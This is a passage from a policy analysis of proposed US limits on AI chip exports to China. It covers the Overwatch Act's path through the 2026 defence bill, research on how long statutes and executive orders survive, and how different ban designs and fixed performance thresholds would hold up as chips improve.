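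The scandal made it politically harder to remove Overwatch at the stage where GAIN had died, but it probably did not create the bill's majority. It is not yet clear how hard the White House fought in the closing weeks of 2026. If it had already decided to accept a shorter ban, the scandal mattered less.

A Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on the day of the hearing found that 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. On a broader question, 64 percent said chip trade policy should prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage, while 24 percent favoured letting American companies sell abroad. Banks said that "over 60 per cent" were against sending China the best chips, which seems to combine answers to the two questions.

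The results suggest that members would not suffer politically for voting yes. They are weak evidence for why Congress changed course, because they do not show that opinion had changed since 2025 and they appeared after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bills.

The technology industry is divided over chip exports. Chipmakers want to sell to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared the exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In the encryption fight of the 1990s, most of the industry sided with exporters, so a member of Congress who voted for controls had few allies in business.

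This division also existed in 2025, when GAIN would have given American developers priority access to chips. Overwatch offered them more, because its exemption for trusted companies would make it easier to build data centres abroad. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group outside the industry, praised the bill for "pairing congressional oversight with faster exports to trusted allies" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*. The exemption made it easier to defend the bill against the claim that it would hurt American companies, but it was already in the January version, so it cannot explain what changed late in the year.

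### The position on 9 December 2026

WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) reported on 9 December that Banks had announced that the final text of the defence bill included Overwatch. The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, was due to take up the bill that day, before votes in both chambers. The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. The timing was a risk because leaders might combine the bill with a temporary spending measure and draw it into a dispute over government funding.

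The bill had not reached Trump, and a veto would block far more than the chip limits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains the annual intelligence bill, a State Department authorisation, a water projects act and a forestry act, each with supporters who have no particular interest in chip exports.

It is harder to tell whether Congress could override a veto. The House's July version got 216 of 428 votes, and an override with the same number voting would take 286. The negotiated text should attract more Democrats than the July version, which was largely a Republican bill. But an override would still require enough Republicans to vote against their own president, and no vote so far has shown how many would do that over chips.

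## Would AI export limits last longer if Congress wrote them into law?

If Trump signs the defence bill, American limits on AI chip sales to China will rest partly on an act of Congress instead of entirely on agency rules. Repealing an act is much harder than rewriting a rule. But presidents can weaken many statutory limits without a repeal, so how long a limit lasts depends heavily on how Congress designs it.

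### How long laws and executive orders survive

Congress rarely repeals important laws. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress. No government publication lists repeals, so they searched old newspapers and reference books, as they explain in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015). They then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live with an illness, to find out what leads Congress to repeal a law sooner.

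Party politics mattered most. Congress was most likely to repeal laws when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. For the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995, the model predicted that a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity would increase the probability of repeal by 208 percent. Greater unity made no difference in a majority that had already controlled both chambers for a decade.

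Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, describes another study with Birkhead that sorted every bill from a 60-year period into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. One reason is that a new law can offer something to many different members, while a repeal only restores the earlier policy. The 2026 defence bill is an extreme example of a bill that offers something to many members. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it runs to more than 4,000 pages and combines the chip limits with a ban on Chinese vehicles and new aviation safety rules. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that the risk of repeal drops sharply about ten years after a law passes, as companies and voters come to rely on it.

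Congress can weaken a law without repealing it, though. After Republicans failed to repeal the 2010 health insurance law known as Obamacare, they cut its penalty for going without insurance to zero. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that significant laws written by diverse coalitions were more likely to be amended than those written by strong, unified ones. Divided government at the time of passage and disagreement between the House and Senate also affected how likely a law was to be amended.

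These findings suggest that Congress is more likely to amend Overwatch than to repeal it. Although Republicans wrote the House bill, members of both parties supported it, so neither party has much reason to campaign against it as the other's achievement. But later members tend to amend laws passed by such mixed coalitions. A paragraph in a future defence bill could raise the chip threshold and attract much less attention than a repeal.

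*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis to study revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. It found that how long an order lasted depended on its own features and on later changes in the political climate. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript, presidents later altered half of all executive orders from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group.

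Presidents also altered fewer orders when they faced an opposing or cohesive Congress, or high public disapproval, according to the manuscript. If the same is true of agency rules, an executive restriction on chips is more likely to last when Congress opposes the president. The quick reversals of 2025 and 2026 fit that pattern, because Trump's party controlled both chambers.

A change of party in the White House made little difference to how often executive orders were reversed. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* put the average annual rate of reversals at 7.8 percent after a change of party and 7.1 percent without one. The gap may be small because most orders are routine. Some revocations only clear out old orders. In 1986 President Reagan cancelled more than 360 orders at once, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive.

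These numbers can't be used to calculate how many times longer statutes last than executive actions. The average of 1.3 repeals is a count, not a share of the laws in force, and the figures for executive orders don't cover agency rules, which contain most chip controls. Formal revocation is also a poor measure of when a control ends. For example, BIS left the diffusion rule in its regulations for 555 days after saying it would not enforce it.

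### Why export limits may behave differently

Ragusa's explanation of why laws become hard to repeal applies less well to an export ban. Laws such as Social Security last because many people receive a benefit they would fight to keep. An export ban instead imposes large costs on a few companies in return for a security benefit spread across the whole country. Nvidia knows what it would gain from repeal, while few voters would notice a small change in China's computing power. Repealing a chip ban could therefore be easier than repealing a social programme of the same age.

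However, some companies would benefit from keeping the law, including American AI developers with Chinese competitors. If cloud companies relied on Overwatch's exemption for trusted firms to build data centres abroad, they would have a reason to protect at least that part of the act.

The model in *Persistent Unilateral Action* shows how a president's action can also last if it strengthens an interest group, which weakens later opposition. This probably helps permissive rules more than restrictive ones. Banks and phone makers had a reason to defend looser encryption rules because they benefited from them, whereas a ban on chip sales mainly gives Nvidia a reason to oppose it. The H200 rule has not created much of a constituency yet, because the chip's sales in China have been so small.

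Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress often repealed laws made for war soon after the war ended, but export controls have not followed that pattern. Congress considered the 1949 act temporary but renewed it for two decades, and Britain's 1939 act outlived the Second World War by more than half a century. Competition with China has no obvious end date that would prompt Congress to reconsider a chip ban.

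### What could weaken each kind of limit

Congress can choose among several designs, which differ most in what happens if it takes no further action.

| Design | If Congress does nothing more | How it could weaken without repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban | The ban continues | Smuggling, redesigned chips, rented computing power or a refusal to enforce it |
| Ban with a sunset | The ban ends on the set date | Expiry, as well as everything that weakens a fixed ban |
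| Threshold the executive may revise | The ban continues at the executive's chosen level | A higher threshold or a new way of measuring chips |
| Advance notice with possible disapproval | The sale goes ahead | Generous licensing, vague certifications or a waiver |
| Duty to report | The executive keeps full control | Late or uninformative reports |

**Fixed bans.** A fixed ban without a waiver is the hardest of these for a president to undo, but Congress has often included a waiver. The AECA, for instance, prohibits arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism but lets the president waive the ban after notifying Congress and finding that a sale is essential to national security. Khawam argues that leaving an emergency waiver out of Overwatch is defensible because no plausible emergency would require sending advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran. That seems right, and the arms sales of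 2025 and 2026 show how readily an administration will use an emergency waiver.

Even a ban with no waiver works only if officials enforce it. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, but on 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He then extended the pause repeatedly while he arranged a sale.

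A chip ban would be harder to ignore than the TikTok ban because exporters need a licence. The government could keep TikTok running by doing nothing, but to let Nvidia ship a banned chip, Commerce would have to issue a licence that the statute forbids or promise not to prosecute Nvidia for exporting without one. Nvidia's lawyers would probably worry about either arrangement, since a later administration might not honour it. Still, ECRA limits judicial review, so an outsider who objected would struggle to get a court to intervene.

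Smuggling is a more ordinary threat to a statutory ban. Nvidia chips have reached China despite the existing restrictions, and a statute does not by itself provide more inspectors. A president who disliked the ban could leave it formally in force but give BIS too few staff to investigate suspicious buyers.

Chinese companies could also rent access over the internet to chips in other countries that they cannot buy. Mast's June text covered exports, re-exports and transfers of chips, but a company that uses a foreign data centre does not need to receive a chip. BIS addressed this in November 2026 with its rule on large remote customers. If the final act does not cover remote access, that rule will remain an executive restriction, and a president could weaken the statutory ban considerably by withdrawing the rule.

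A sunset date shifts the benefit of delay from a ban's supporters to its opponents. While the ban is in force, 41 senators can usually protect it by refusing to end debate on a repeal. After it expires, Congress may need a new large majority to restore it, because 34 senators can sustain a president's veto of the renewal.

Once a statutory ban expired, whether the restrictions continued would depend on the executive. A president who supported them could replace the ban with a BIS rule under ECRA, so the expiry would matter only under a president who opposed them.

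Faisal reports that the version of Overwatch added to the defence bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. The words "at least" fit a temporary lock on the threshold better than a sunset. In Mast's earlier text, the ban had no expiry date, but Commerce could revise the thresholds after 24 months. If the 18-month period works the same way, the ban would continue after mid-2028 unless officials raised the threshold, whereas a sunset would end it unless Congress renewed it.

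If the executive can change the threshold, a ban may remain in law while covering fewer and fewer products, as happened with the computer controls of the 1990s. The Overwatch bill would require a finding that any change has no adverse effect on national security. That standard is demanding on paper, but the officials who want the change would also make the finding. The computer law also required justifications, and they did little to restrain presidents.

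Congress could make the performance threshold harder to manipulate by requiring an outside review before a change takes effect, or by limiting how much it can rise at once. Congress would also need to specify in the act how to measure performance. If the law borrows BIS's definition of processing performance, BIS might loosen the ban by changing the formula. Bush replaced the unit of measurement for computers in 2006 without a vote in Congress.

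**Reporting duties.** A duty to report is probably the easiest of these designs to preserve, because it constrains the president so little. It prevents no sales, and officials can comply while telling Congress very little of use. Its main value is the evidence it can provide for a later law. If Commerce reported that most H200 licences went to companies linked to the Chinese military, for instance, members could use that finding to demand a ban.

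### How quickly would a fixed threshold become outdated?

The answer depends on how fast chips improve. According to Nvidia's specifications, its A100 chip of May 2020 scores about 5,000 on the scale of total processing performance that BIS and Overwatch use. The B200, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia announced 46 months later, scores about 36,000. At a constant rate, that is a doubling time of

$$46 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(36{,}000/5{,}000)} \approx 16 \text{ months}.$$

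This estimate is rough because it uses only two chips from one company, and part of the increase came from joining two pieces of silicon in one package. But it is in the same units as the law. At this rate, the best chip's score would grow by a factor of $2^{18/16} \approx 2.2$ in 18 months and $2^{24/16} \approx 2.8$ in 24 months.

The table shows how Overwatch's two limits would compare with the best available chip if Congress and Commerce left the limits unchanged. The comparison starts with the B200 as the best chip when the ban begins. In practice, newer chips would make the gap wider from the start.

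| | At the start | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the best chip | 36,000 | About 78,500 | About 101,800 |
| 21,000 limit, as a share of that score | 58% | 27% | 21% |
| 4,800 limit for newer chips, as a share of that score | 13% | 6% | 5% |
| H200, as a share of that score | 44% | 20% | 16% |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If chip performance doubled only every 24 months, the best score would rise by a factor of 1.7 in 18 months and 2 in 24 months. If it doubled every 9.7 months, as the old computer threshold did on average, the score would rise by factors of 3.6 and 5.6. That rate is probably too fast for AI chips, because the computer threshold started far below what the industry was already selling.

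A fixed threshold makes the ban broader over time because ordinary chips eventually reach it. A cheap data centre chip with a tenth of the B200's score would score 3,600 and fall below the 4,800 limit for new chips. If cheap chips also double in performance every 16 months, that chip's successors would pass 4,800 in about seven months, or in ten months if doubling takes 24. The law would then ban the sale of a new low-end chip to China while still allowing Commerce to consider licences for the much faster H200.

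Supporters of the ban would see some of this as success. They want Chinese companies to fall further behind, which happens as the gap between the H200 and the best American chips widens. The ban becomes harder to defend once it covers chips that China can make in large numbers. Nvidia could then argue, as exporters did about computers and encryption, that the law cost it sales without denying China anything.

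A broader ban would also create more opponents. At first it would mainly affect makers of the most powerful chips, but later it would reach makers of cheaper ones too. Because repeals are hard to pass, these companies would probably ask Congress to raise the threshold rather than abolish the ban. Members could support this while claiming that they still opposed selling China the best technology.

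Congress could avoid the problem by tying the limit to the performance of the best chip. If the limit stayed at 58 percent of that performance, it would rise from 21,000 to about 59,000 after two years. Cheap chips would remain outside the ban, but China could buy steadily better ones without Congress voting to allow it. That would largely defeat the purpose for members who want to restrict China's total computing power.

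### Would a review procedure last longer than a ban?

Khawam thinks AI export limits written into law would last longer as a review procedure than as a ban. He argues that Congress designs a ban around the threats and politics of a particular moment, so the ban becomes harder to justify as technology changes. A review procedure can adapt because it does not decide in advance which sales are acceptable. He points out that the Arms Export Control Act's review of arms sales has lasted 50 years through very different geopolitical conditions, in part because it "encodes a process rather than a policy outcome".

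Khawam also objects to the ban's timing. Mast's text would have let Commerce change the thresholds only around the end of Trump's term, which Khawam thinks would signal distrust and invite resistance. He would prefer that sales of the most powerful chips be reviewed too, with informal holds and no emergency waiver.

Khawam is right that a procedure can outlast many changes in policy, but its survival does not mean that restrictions survive too. The arms review has never blocked a sale, which is probably one reason presidents have accepted it. A review of chip sales could likewise last for decades while Commerce approved every application.

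His argument about inertia also weakens the claim that bans are less durable, because he warns that a ban may outlast the reasons for it. This is a good argument that review is more flexible, but it does not show that review would restrict China's access to chips for longer.

The main objection to Khawam is that review cannot stop a determined president who has 34 loyal senators. Khawam acknowledges this, and also that the informal part of the arms review depends on cooperation. He thinks writing committee holds into law would probably backfire, because they work through confidential, voluntary negotiation. Without it, he warns, members would have to let sales through before examining them properly or block them on incomplete information. He also thinks making the holds binding could raise constitutional problems.

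The Trump administration's treatment of arms holds since 2025 makes the reply persuasive for now. Review might work well under a president who broadly agreed with Congress and wanted advice on difficult cases, but it offers much less protection under one who wants to sell, which is when supporters of the restrictions would need it most.

Congress could instead prohibit a chip sale unless both chambers passed a resolution approving it. In 2000 it required the same kind of approval for new unilateral sanctions on food and medicine. This approach would let Congress respond to new circumstances without rewriting the whole law. But few members would want to vote for selling powerful chips to China, even if the sale were harmless, so in practice the procedure might work much like a ban.

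### When the reason for a ban disappears

Ragusa found little evidence that members of Congress repeal laws because they have stopped working. Party advantage explained repeals better. A chip ban that had become pointless could therefore remain law because neither party gained enough from repealing it.

The ban on crude oil exports did little harm until shale production began to rise around 2010, and Congress then took about five years to repeal it. Satellite manufacturers waited longer for Congress to act, from their early complaints around 2000 until 2013.

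A five-year delay would matter more for AI chips. If their performance kept doubling every 16 months, the best chip at the end of the delay would be about 13 times as powerful as the best one at the start. A threshold that made sense at the start could by then cover almost every data centre chip on the market. Chinese manufacturers might also have used their protected home market to become serious competitors abroad.

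Congress can lift a ban later, but if it ends one too early, it cannot recover chips that have already reached China. This favours keeping a strict limit while the danger remains uncertain. However, customers who switch to Chinese chips and software during a ban may never return to American suppliers. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a mistaken sale does not give China a permanent advantage.

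Over 18 or 24 months, the harm from an outdated threshold seems small compared with the risk of letting an administration approve sales above the limit, but over ten years the harm could easily be larger. Congress could reduce the danger of outdated thresholds by guaranteeing itself a vote on new ones every two years, much as the AECA makes it easy to force Senate votes on arms sales. If members failed to agree, the old limits would stay in force, so the president could not loosen them by waiting.
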